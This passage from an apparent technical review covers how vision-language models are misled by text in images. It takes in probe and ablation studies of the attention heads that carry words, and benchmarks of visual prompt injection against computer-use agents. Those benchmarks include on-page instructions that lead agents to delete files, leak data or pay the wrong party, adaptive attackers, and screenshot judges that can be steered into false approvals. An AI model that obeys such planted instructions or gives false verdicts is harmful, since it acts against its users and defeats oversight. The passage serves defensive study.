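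The error also lasted after the sticker was out of sight. The robot recorded each object's identity on a map of the home and didn't check it again. In several trials it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then came back for it, guided only by the map. An inspection system could have the same weakness if one model describes each screenshot and a second model judges the task from the descriptions, because the second model would receive any label the first misread as fact.

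The 67.8% is weak evidence about household robots in general. The original robot identifies objects with a different system that written words don't affect, and Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to study the problem. They argue that the modified robot resembles others that rely on CLIP, and they confirmed the weakness in one of those, which only navigates. The original robot was also unreliable. It completed only ten of 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only at the final step of putting the object down. The researchers used just these 59 tasks so that they could attribute a wrong choice to the sticker.

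The experiment does show a robot accepting a written name in place of an object. SCAM can't show this error, because the object is always present in its photographs. A model checking stock could make the same mistake with an empty shelf, since the shelf label still names the missing product.

### Two texts in the same place

A model can also fail when it is only asked to read text. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces DecoyBench, a set of 300 images in which two different texts overlap, one with sharp outlines and the other made of soft shading. Ten people, two per image, typed what they could read and got both texts completely right in 96.0% of cases.

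Six recent models read the sharp text well but almost never read the soft text. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Full-size images | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp text read exactly | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
| Soft text read exactly | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |

The ranges for the models cover results from two prompts. One asked for all the text in the image. The other explained that there were two texts, described how they differed and told the model to read them one after the other. Even with the second prompt, no model read the soft text in more than 1% of the images.

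The models can read soft text. When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels, the sharp outlines disappeared, and the models read the soft text without error in 93.7% to 100% of cases. The sharp text apparently keeps them from reading the soft text when both are visible.

The models also differed in what they reported when they missed the soft text. When told that there were two texts, the Gemini models usually returned two, but the second was nearly always wrong. Sometimes the model had filled out a few correct letters with likely ones, but more often the second text had nothing to do with the image. The Claude models nearly always returned just one text. That answer is incomplete, but it contains no invented words, and a program that checks for two texts could detect that one is missing.

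İncidelen and colleagues list stamps, watermarks and archival documents as real examples of overlapping text. Suppose a judge checks an invoice with a faint "copy" watermark behind the amounts. If it reads every amount correctly but misses the watermark, it may approve a second payment for the same purchase. An ordinary reading test wouldn't reveal this problem, because the judge would transcribe the main text almost perfectly.

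How often this happens with real documents is unknown. The 300 images all use one style, with the two texts matched letter for letter. A stamp usually has its own color and size and covers only part of the page, which should make it easier to separate from the text beneath. The models could read the soft text in the reduced images, so running them again on a smaller copy of each document might find some watermarks they missed the first time, but the small print would be unreadable.

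## Measurements inside the networks

A judge that answers "yes" to the failed payment may have missed the error banner, or it may have detected the banner and still followed the log. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. When a model is open, researchers can examine the vectors it computes between the image and the answer, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

### What attention, probes and ablation can prove

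Each self-attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, including the vectors for image patches, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on a weighted average:

output for token i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j

Here A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, and v_j is what the head extracts from token j. The weights show where a head gets its information, but not what that information is or whether later layers use it.

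A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. They record the vector h at some layer for many images and fit something as simple as p = σ(w · h + b), where σ turns the sum into a probability. If the probe can tell from new vectors whether a screenshot has an error banner, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that usually comes with a banner, such as a patch of red.

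Ablation means switching off part of a network to see whether its answers change. If they do, the part was contributing to them. But almost any damage can change some answers, so a good experiment also switches off randomly chosen parts of the same size for comparison. In a related method, activation patching, researchers replace a part's activity with activity recorded from another input.

### The heads that carry written words

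CLIP's Vision Transformer encoders add a class token to the image patches, and its final vector serves as the summary of the image. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the attention heads that pass written words into this summary. They wrote a wrong category name on each picture in a 100-category version of ImageNet and trained two probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually across layers. The word probe's accuracy was low in the first half of the network, then rose abruptly to more than 99% in the last layer of every encoder.

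They then put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for every head,

text share = class token's attention to patches with text ÷ its attention to all patches

They switched off heads one at a time, starting with the one with the highest share, and kept each head off if that raised accuracy on the pictures with wrong words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full point. To switch off a head, they set only its contribution to the class token to zero, so the patch vectors did not change.

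The identified heads make up 4.5% to 10.1% of the total. The table gives accuracy on the 100 categories for five encoders, from smallest to largest.

| Encoder | Heads switched off | Ordinary pictures | Wrong word added | Wrong word, heads off | Wrong word, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
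| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off the heads raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points, recovering 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the words. The wrong words also had less influence when Hufe and colleagues forced these heads to attend less to the patches, and more influence when they forced them to attend more. That is stronger evidence than switching off the heads alone, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce both results. The method also helped a medical model that classifies skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, added words lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

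The alteration also makes the encoders worse at reading. Their accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points on a test that requires matching a picture of a word to the right entry in a list. Hufe and colleagues say that the altered encoders are unsuitable wherever text recognition is useful, which rules out most inspection of screenshots and documents. A judge built on one might be less easily misled by the grey "payment complete" label, but it would have more trouble reading the error banner.

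Finding the text with ordinary software and blurring it worked better on every encoder, as the last column of the table shows. Blurring would hide the banner too. The ablation is mainly useful as evidence that a small part of the encoder is responsible for much of the tendency to misidentify objects because of written words.

### Finding the heads without labels

A head can attend to writing without passing on what it says. In their work on training-free localization, Liu and colleagues therefore score each patch by both the attention it receives and what it contributes:

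score = A · (V − F)

A is the head's attention to the patch, V is how strongly the patch carries some feature, and F is the head's weighted average of that feature over all patches. Nobody knows in advance which feature represents writing, so the search averages results over many random directions in the head's output. It uses 1,280 pictures with text added at known positions and takes less than a minute per encoder.

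Later in 2026 the same group removed the need for added text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, train a small network that breaks the output of each late head into many features, each active on few images. For every feature they collect the images that activate it most and calculate

clarity = average cosine similarity between all pairs of these images

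A feature's clarity score is high when the pictures that activate it look alike, as with a feature for Siamese cats. A feature for writing scores low because its pictures have nothing in common except some text. The heads to switch off are those whose features have low clarity.

The next table shows accuracy averaged over the same five encoder sizes and three sets of images with misleading words, most of them on sticky notes.

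| How the heads were found | All heads on | Chosen heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to text (Dyslexify) | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| Random directions | 53.7% | 75.0% |
| Clarity score | 51.9% | 74.4% |

Both newer methods do better than Dyslexify, and they perform about equally well. Liu and colleagues ran Dyslexify themselves on the same small sample of images that their random-direction method used, and their method led by an average of 6.1 points across four sets of images. On the three sets in the table, its lead over Dyslexify's published figures is 4.6 points. The clarity method's largest single gain was 46.9 points, but only for one encoder on a set of fewer than 200 photographs.

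The clarity-score study also has the most thorough check against chance. For each encoder, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the chosen set. Switching off the random sets changed accuracy by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the encoder, while switching off the chosen low-clarity heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. The choice of heads clearly matters, although the best random set for the largest encoder came within 0.2 points of the chosen set.

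These heads seem to respond to the look of writing more than to its meaning. In the smallest encoder, scrambled letter shapes produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, with a correlation of 0.98. Switching a head off only when its output is unusually strong reduced the average loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points. This refinement is less useful for screenshots, which are full of writing and would probably trigger it nearly every time. The study did not measure how much reading ability the encoders lost.

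### Small gains in full models

A full vision-language model usually receives the vectors for all the patches, so words in the image can reach the language model even if they never enter the class token. Hufe and colleagues therefore warn that their method may not carry over to such models. Liu and colleagues instead set the chosen heads' output to zero for every patch. On RIO-Bench, this raised the accuracy of full models by less than two points.

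Even these gains don't depend much on finding the right heads. In the clarity-score study, switching off a random set of heads worked about as well as switching off the chosen ones on the easy and medium questions. On the hard questions, switching off the chosen heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166 than the random set did. InternVL3.5-8B hardly changed. The heads that carry words therefore explain much of what goes wrong in CLIP but little of what goes wrong in a full model. Waseda and colleagues similarly found that training the language model helped Qwen2.5-VL far more than training its encoder.

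### Attention to the right place, and a wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied attention in the language model, using images in which people had marked the region that contains the answer. The early layers attended mostly to the question. Deeper layers attended more to the image and concentrated on the marked region, even when the model answered incorrectly. The pattern appeared in several families of open models.

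To test whether this attention was useful, the researchers darkened the parts of each image that received little of it and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 3.6 to 11.1 points in eight models. Telling the models to attend to the visual evidence raised or lowered that share by less than one point. All four test sets involved reading text in documents, receipts, infographics or photographs.

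This is weaker evidence for "seeing" than the title suggests. A model can attend to the total on an invoice and still misread a digit, because attention shows only where information came from. Darkening the rest of the image may also make the text easier to read, which would improve seeing itself. For the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, the researchers used attention from Qwen2.5-VL for technical reasons, so those gains don't show where the models themselves were attending.

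### The blue banana

Probes can test more directly whether the information is there. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models 493 pictures of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue banana. At each layer, they calculated which color word the model would favor if it stopped there. In the seven smaller models, the color in the image overtook the object's usual color between 36% and 71% of the way through the network. By the last layer, the color in the image was ahead in 58% to 96% of the pictures, depending on the model.

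The probes did equally well whether the model got the color right or wrong, and their confidence differed by less than 0.03 between the two cases. Their AUC was already above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network and exceeded 0.99 by the middle. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the color but fail to use it in their answers.

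Activation patching supports this. While a model processed the picture of a blue banana, the researchers replaced the model's vectors at one layer with those from a yellow banana. Across nine models, 60% to 84% of the answers switched from the color in the picture to the usual color. Replacing only the text vectors changed at most 2% of answers, so the image vectors at that layer carry the color that decides the answer. But this doesn't explain the original mistakes, since a model given vectors from a yellow banana should output "yellow".

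Repairing wrong answers would be better evidence, and the researchers tried this in three models by pushing the vectors in the direction that separates altered pictures from ordinary ones. The better of two versions raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points, repairing a net 14% to 29% of the errors. The study also reports that the final lead of the image's color over the usual color predicts success, with a correlation of 0.85 across seven models. This is nearly circular, because success here means that the image's color is ahead in the final layer.

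The probe result is still the strongest part of the study, but it has two limits. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have used features that merely accompany the color. Also, the color of a whole object fills many image patches, unlike a missing confirmation number, so a model could reliably encode the color but fail to encode that the number is missing.

### Heads that copy a false count

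*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler way to establish what a model can see. The researchers first asked three open models how many objects were in a picture and, for each model, kept only the pictures it had counted correctly. They then asked for a description, using a prompt that overstated the number by one to five. The models usually gave the true count when there were two to four objects, but with more than four they adopted the false count in as many as 80% to 90% of cases and often described objects that weren't there.

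The researchers switched off attention heads in the language model one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average value, to find the heads whose removal made the model return to the true count. They then switched off the top three or ten at once.

| Model | Heads off | False count, before | False count, random heads off | False count, chosen heads off | True count, before | True count, chosen heads off |
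|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Intervening on random heads from the same layers made little difference. Intervening on the chosen heads also reduced the copying of a false color, so these heads do more than handle numbers. Counting accuracy on a neutral question changed by about one point in two models and improved by four points in LLaVA-OneVision. The models could still repeat a sentence when asked to.

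Many of these heads are in the language model's first layer. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision systems but the same underlying language model, and their two most important heads are the same. The copying therefore seems to come from the language model. In this experiment the request itself contained the false claim, so it is still unknown whether the same heads would copy a claim from an agent's log.

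### Can a probe detect an answer that didn't come from the image?

*Mirage Probes* tests whether a model's internal activity could warn a company when its judge answers without using the screenshot. The answer alone can't show whether the model used the picture, so the researchers run each question with and without it. They label an answer "mirage-like" if both runs give the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model says it can't answer once the picture is gone.

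To keep the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers paired two phrasings of the same question about the same image when the phrasings had received different labels. On these pairs, simple probes on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, were right 57% to 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the answers scored 45% to 67%. The probes therefore detect something beyond the wording of the answers, but not very reliably.

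Suppose a probe correctly classifies 75% of the verdicts that use the screenshot and 75% of those that ignore it. If 50 of a judge's 1,000 verdicts ignore the screenshot, the probe will flag about 38 of them, but it will also flag about 238 of the 950 that use it. Only about one in seven of its warnings will be correct.

Probes trained on the difference between the model's internal activity with and without the image reached 97%. But the labels come from comparing the same two runs, and one label applies only when the model declined to answer without the image. The probes may largely be detecting that refusal. A company could get much the same information by running its judge twice and comparing the answers.

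The labels also limit what these probes can show, because a model that gives the same answer without the picture may still have used the picture when it had one. The probes may therefore detect questions that a model can answer by guessing, rather than answers it gave without using the picture. The researchers describe their main claim as correlational. They also hypothesize that some mirages are guessed from the text and others are based on a false internal picture, which they leave for later experiments to test.

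### Seeing, weighing or both

Errors arise in both the image encoder and the language model. The false-count experiment is the clearest case of the language model giving text too much weight, because the models had already counted the same pictures correctly and a few attention heads in the language model accounted for most of the errors. The blue banana case also suggests this. CLIP's trouble with written words arises earlier, in the encoder, where a word can distort the summary of the image before any language model receives it.

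The two faults also make each other worse. In the false-count experiment, the models were less confident in larger counts, even correct ones, and were most likely to abandon them. Barua and colleagues' formula predicts this, since text more easily outweighs weaker evidence from the image. A sharper screenshot could therefore help a judge that has trouble reading the banner, but it would do little for one that reads it easily and still follows the log.

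All these measurements come from CLIP encoders and open models. The full models range from about 2 to 72 billion parameters, most have 14 billion or fewer, and many date from 2024 or earlier. GPT, Claude and Gemini models make similar mistakes when tested, which suggests that the same mechanisms operate in them, but similar mistakes can have different causes. A company that uses one of these models through an API can't check its mechanisms, because it can't access the activations that a probe needs.

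## Trials of agents that follow instructions shown on screen

In most of the tests so far, a misled model gives a wrong answer. A computer-use agent acts on what it reads, so text on a screen can also lead it to send a private file, delete a folder or pay the wrong person. Experimenters measure this by adding an instruction the user never gave to a page the agent has to visit and recording what the agent does.

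### The agent loop

A computer-use agent works in a loop. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's task and a record of the earlier steps. The model chooses an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing a line of text. The program carries out the action, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished.

Every round adds a whole screenshot to the model's input. In the payment example, the user's request may be a single sentence, while the screenshots contain menus, advertisements, the supplier's messages and anything else that is open. All of this enters the same sequence as the request, and the image vectors don't reliably mark who wrote the words in the picture. The model therefore has to infer which instructions come from its user. Developers train models to do this, but the basic design doesn't guarantee that they get it right.

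Anthropic says browsers make the problem worse because any page, embedded document or advertisement may contain instructions, and because an agent in a browser can do many things an attacker would want, such as filling in forms and downloading files. The attacker also doesn't need to pick a victim, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarizes those inboxes.

Text on a screen can contain false information or instructions to the agent. An agent misled by the grey "payment complete" label is still trying to pay the supplier, but one that obeys a visual prompt injection has taken on a different goal, such as uploading a file. Checking the bank's records would correct the mistake about the payment but wouldn't stop the upload. To prevent the upload, the agent has to keep track of who is entitled to give it instructions.

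### 306 cases on five platforms

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases set on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, the user asks for something harmless and leaves the agent unsupervised, and the site shows the agent an attacker's instruction. About a quarter of these instructions call for an unauthorized action, such as deleting files, a fifth call for leaking private data, and the rest call for both. Of the 306 cases, 219 test agents with full access to a computer and 87 test agents that work only in a browser.

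An attempt means that the agent took any action toward the attacker's goal, and a success means that it completed every step. Both rates are shares of all cases:

attempted rate = cases attempted ÷ all cases
success rate = cases completed ÷ all cases

Three language models read the agent's log and decided by majority vote whether it showed an attempt and whether it showed a success. On 100 logs that people had also labeled, the vote matched the human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% of the time for successes. That is accurate enough for the high rates in this study, but not to reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%.

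The rates at which an agent attempts and completes an attacker's task can differ greatly. UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate screens, attempted the task in 79% of the Amazon cases and 70% of the Messenger cases but never completed it. It often clicked in the wrong place and had trouble with ordinary tasks too. A low success rate may therefore reflect incompetence rather than resistance to the attack, and a more capable agent that attempted the attacker's task as often would do more damage.

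The table gives success rates for four of the eight agents in the main test, two of which use Claude Sonnet 3.7.

| Platform | User's task | Sonnet 3.5, computer | Sonnet 3.7, computer | Sonnet 3.7, browser | GPT-5, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Buy the cheapest glasses | 4.4% | 31.7% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Booking.com | Book the cheapest hotel | 12.2% | 36.7% | 98.3% | 84.2% |
| BBC News | Summarize the news | 0% | 16.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
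| Messenger | Reply to messages | 51.3% | 46.2% | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Email | Reply to or summarize emails | 44.9% | 37.2% | 36.7% | 50.0% |

The study's headline attack success rates, 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents, are the highest on any one platform. The 51% comes from only 13 cases, each run three times. Over all 219 computer-use cases, the rate works out to about 13% for Sonnet 3.5 and 30% for Sonnet 3.7. The newer model did worse mainly because it recognized fewer attacks. On Booking.com, Sonnet 3.5 identified the instruction as an attack and declined it in 64.4% of runs, compared with 16.7% for Sonnet 3.7.

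Only the computer-use results are a fair test of how agents respond to instructions they see, because those agents work from screenshots. The browser agents can also use the page's code, which contains the attacker's instruction, so their near-total failure on the shopping, travel and news sites may have little to do with vision.

On the email platform, the user's task made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of runs when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user had asked for just a summary. Cao and colleagues conclude that an agent is more likely to adopt an instruction that resembles its task. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because the same model attempted the attacker's task in 94.7% of runs on BBC News, where the user also wanted just a summary.

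### Limited help from the defenses of 2025

Cao and colleagues added a warning to the agents' standing instructions, telling them to ignore anything on the screen that didn't fit the user's request. The warning lowered the rates for some combinations of model and platform and raised them for others. Warnings also did little in the tests with altered images and misleading labels.

They also attribute the computer-use agents' lower rates to Anthropic's own defenses, which combine training with an extra protective layer. The evidence for this is weak. Sonnet 3.7 had the same training in both set-ups, so training can't explain why its rate on Amazon was 31.7% as a computer-use agent and 100% in the other set-up. The extra layer might explain the difference, but the agents also faced different attack tasks and received the pages differently. On Messenger, the protected agent's rate was higher,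 at 46.2% against 16.7%.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent tests show much lower rates for some of their successors.

### Rates that developers publish

Developers report many of the newer results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still showed high attack success rates for screen-based work. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In one coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

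By September the rates were far lower. The table shows three tests of Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's card for that model.

| Test | How the agent sees the attack | Can the attacker adapt? | Attempts per scenario | Successes | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, screen-based part | Graphical interface | No, the attacks are fixed | Up to 15 | 4.1% chance within 15 attempts | Not reported |
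| Computer-use test | Graphical interface | Yes, it trains on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser test | Screenshots or page text | No, the attacks come from tests on an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

The security company Gray Swan built its benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark uses attacks from public competitions that worked across many models. The scenarios involve serious harm, such as stolen data or an unintended payment. Overall, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. Nearly all of that risk came from screen-based work, since the chance was 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools.

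Other companies' models did worse on this benchmark. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, which used an earlier version of the benchmark, Anthropic gives 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. These totals mix screen-based work with coding and other tools, so they aren't rates for the visual channel. They also come from a competitor's system card, although Gray Swan ran the September comparison, and neither GPT-5.6 nor Gemini 3.7 Flash is its maker's newest model. Fable 5.1 isn't Anthropic's newest model either, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.

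Reasoning seems to protect some models. In the September card, 0.18% of attempts succeeded with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off. The July card reported almost the same computer-use attack success rate for Opus 5 with and without reasoning, but Gray Swan later found that the runs labeled "without thinking" had also used reasoning. A company that turns reasoning off to save money could lose much of the reported protection.

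When one of Anthropic's filters for dangerous topics blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in about 16% of attempts in the browser test, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The published rate therefore describes the whole product, including its fallback models.

### What a stronger attacker can do

The best results come from browser agents with Anthropic's "auto mode" turned on. Auto mode combines a detector that checks content before the model acts on it with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios or against Fable 5.1 in 110. The Decoder called the Opus 5 result a big deal because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

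If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. Opus 5 faced ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none of the 1,290 succeeded, which gives an upper limit of about 0.23%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are hardly independent. If we count each scenario once, the limit is about 2.3%.

A more serious problem is that the attackers didn't get to study the system they were attacking. In the September version, they developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran the same attacks on newer models. The result shows that auto mode stops attacks from that collection, but it is much weaker evidence of how auto mode would perform against an attacker who can practice on it.

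Anthropic's coding tests show how large that difference can be. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, the success rate rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. Both attackers had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know the target system and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. But each model was the same in both tests, so a low success rate partly reflects the attacker's skill. Anthropic reports results for the stronger attacker only on coding, so we can't assume the 0.07% rate for computer use would stay that low against a similarly improved attacker.

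The detector also helped less with screen-based work. In the coding test with the original attacker, it cut Fable 5.1's rate from 9.26% to 2.05%. In the computer-use test, it didn't change Fable 5.1's rate and lowered the rate for Opus 5 without reasoning only from 3.57% to 3.29%. Instructions may be harder to detect in a screenshot than in plain text, but these tests don't isolate the reason.

### A small rate over many encounters

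An agent that works all day may meet many attacks, so a low rate per encounter can still add up to a high risk. If each encounter succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n encounters is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The agent has to resist the on-screen instructions every time. If they succeed with probability p at each encounter, the chance of resisting all n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of resisting 100 encounters is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

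| Success rate per encounter | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 50.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | more than 99.9% |
| 3.1% | 27.0% | 95.7% | more than 99.9% |

The top row uses Fable 5.1's rate in the computer-use test, and the bottom row uses GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for a single attempt in the July benchmark. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to compare the models.

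Most pages contain no attack, but the published tests make sure that the agent meets one, so they don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. As an invented example, suppose that one page in 10,000 contains an instruction aimed at agents, that such instructions succeed 1% of the time, and that an agent visits 100 pages a day. The agent will meet three or four attacks a year and have about a 3.6% chance of following at least one. A company with 1,000 such agents should expect about 36 successful attacks a year.

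### When encounters aren't independent

The formula can be badly wrong when an attacker repeats the same attack against the same agent. In the July computer-use test, 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%). If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would break a given scenario about 66% of the time, and about nine of the 14 scenarios would have at least one success. In fact, all 15 successes were in one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

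The average is therefore a poor estimate of any one user's risk. A user whose work resembles the 13 other scenarios faces a much lower risk than 0.54%, and one whose work resembles the vulnerable scenario faces a much higher one. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show the same pattern. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would give 38% within 15 attempts if they were independent, but the measured figure was 20.0% because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others. The calculation for independent attempts works better for an agent that meets a different attack in a different setting each time, because each encounter is then closer to a random draw from the full range of attacks and settings.

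Copies of the same agent can also fail together. Suppose an email with an instruction to make a bad payment reaches 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of following it. If the copies respond independently, about ten will make the payment. If they all respond alike, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number is ten in both cases, but a company could easily recover from ten bad payments and might not recover from a thousand. Real agents fall between these two cases because their tasks and screens differ.

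An attacker who learns from failures also breaks the assumption, because the success rate rises from one attempt to the next. If somebody notices the first suspicious message and blocks its source, the rate falls instead.

### The judge sees the same screen

These trials test agents that carry out tasks. A judge that only reviews screenshots has fewer ways to cause harm, since it can't send a file or make a payment, but an attacker needs only a false verdict from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed far fewer instructions when summarizing emails than when replying to them, which might suggest that a judge is safer. However, if Cao and colleagues are right that instructions close to an agent's task are more likely to work, an instruction to approve a payment could be unusually effective against a judge, because giving verdicts is its task.

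A company may also count on the judge to catch an agent that has followed an attacker's instruction. Suppose a page carries instructions aimed at both the agent and the judge, and each model follows them 2% of the time. Both will fail in one case in 2,500 if their failures are independent, but in one case in 50 if they always fail on the same pages, in which case the judge adds no protection against that attack. Using a judge from another company should help, but it won't make the failures independent. Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked across different models. In Anthropic's browser test, some attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 also succeeded against newer models when the extra safeguards were off.

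## Screenshot judges compared with what actually happened

A judge can pass failed work even when nobody has planted text to mislead it. To measure a judge's error rate without such attacks, researchers let computer-use agents attempt ordinary tasks, give the judge the screenshots, and compare its verdicts with what actually happened.

Developers need verdicts on thousands of runs so they can compare agents by success rate, train new agents on successful runs, and reward agents during training for finishing a task. A programmer can write a check that inspects the files or databases after a run, but every task needs its own check. Developers use vision-language models as judges because they can look at screenshots of almost any program. However, an agent trained on runs that the judge wrongly passed may learn to repeat the failures.

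Researchers check judges against either human labels or the actual state of the software. People produce the labels by reviewing the record of a run, while a program reads the state from files, settings and databases. In the payment example, a person would look for the error banner and a program would look for the payment in the bank's records. Either can be wrong, since a person can't see what the screen doesn't show and a program can look in the wrong place.

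### Agreement with people who see the same screens

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 181 office tasks for Windows, most of which involve several programs. Its judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, checks whether the agent finished the task and reached checkpoints along the way, such as opening the right file. Two people graded the same runs on 100 of the tasks, with 518 checkpoints. The judge's agreement with their consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87 for the checkpoints and 0.83 for the final verdicts.

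Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two sides agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave out its usual number of passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a group of people each pass 20 of 100 runs, including 17 that both pass. They agree on those 17 and on 77 failures, so p_o is 94%. By chance, they would both pass 4% of the runs and both fail 64%, so p_e is 68%, and kappa is 0.26 ÷ 0.32, or 0.81.

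Like accuracy, kappa doesn't distinguish false acceptance from false rejection. The judge in this example passes three of the 80 runs that people marked as failures, a false acceptance rate of about 4%. A judge that passed all 20 successes and six of the failures would have a slightly higher kappa, 0.83, but twice the false acceptance rate.

A more important limit is that the people graded the same recorded runs as the judge. If a file looks saved but isn't, both will probably pass it, and kappa will count this as agreement. The WindowsWorld result is good evidence that a model can interpret these screens much as people do, but weaker evidence that its verdicts are true.

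### A judge and a coded check

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a model judge with checks written in code. They sampled 120 tasks from a set covering 33 desktop programs and asked people to grade the completed runs. The coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks (94%), while the model judge matched it on 95 (79%).

The gap was smaller on individual requirements, where the coded checks agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. A run must meet every requirement to succeed, and tasks average about seven, so errors add up. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get all seven right only about 57% of the time. It did better than that on whole tasks, partly because an error on one requirement often doesn't matter when the run has already failed another.

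The coded checks needed a lot of repair to become this good. In 450 practice runs, Wei and colleagues found 76 in which the code was at fault. A model's verdicts helped them find the faults. One check looked for a photo program's tags in the wrong database, so it marked four requirements as failed when the agent had met them. Before the repairs, the coded checks agreed with people 85.2% of the time, not far above the model judge. The comparison favors code somewhat, because the researchers left out 17 tasks with requirements that code couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes.

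### False acceptance in three environments

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the two error rates separately. They ran agents in AndroidWorld (phone apps), OSWorld (desktop programs) and ScienceBoard (scientific software), and used each benchmark's official check of the software's state as the standard. Their simple judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received only the user's request and the final screenshot, and answered in one word.

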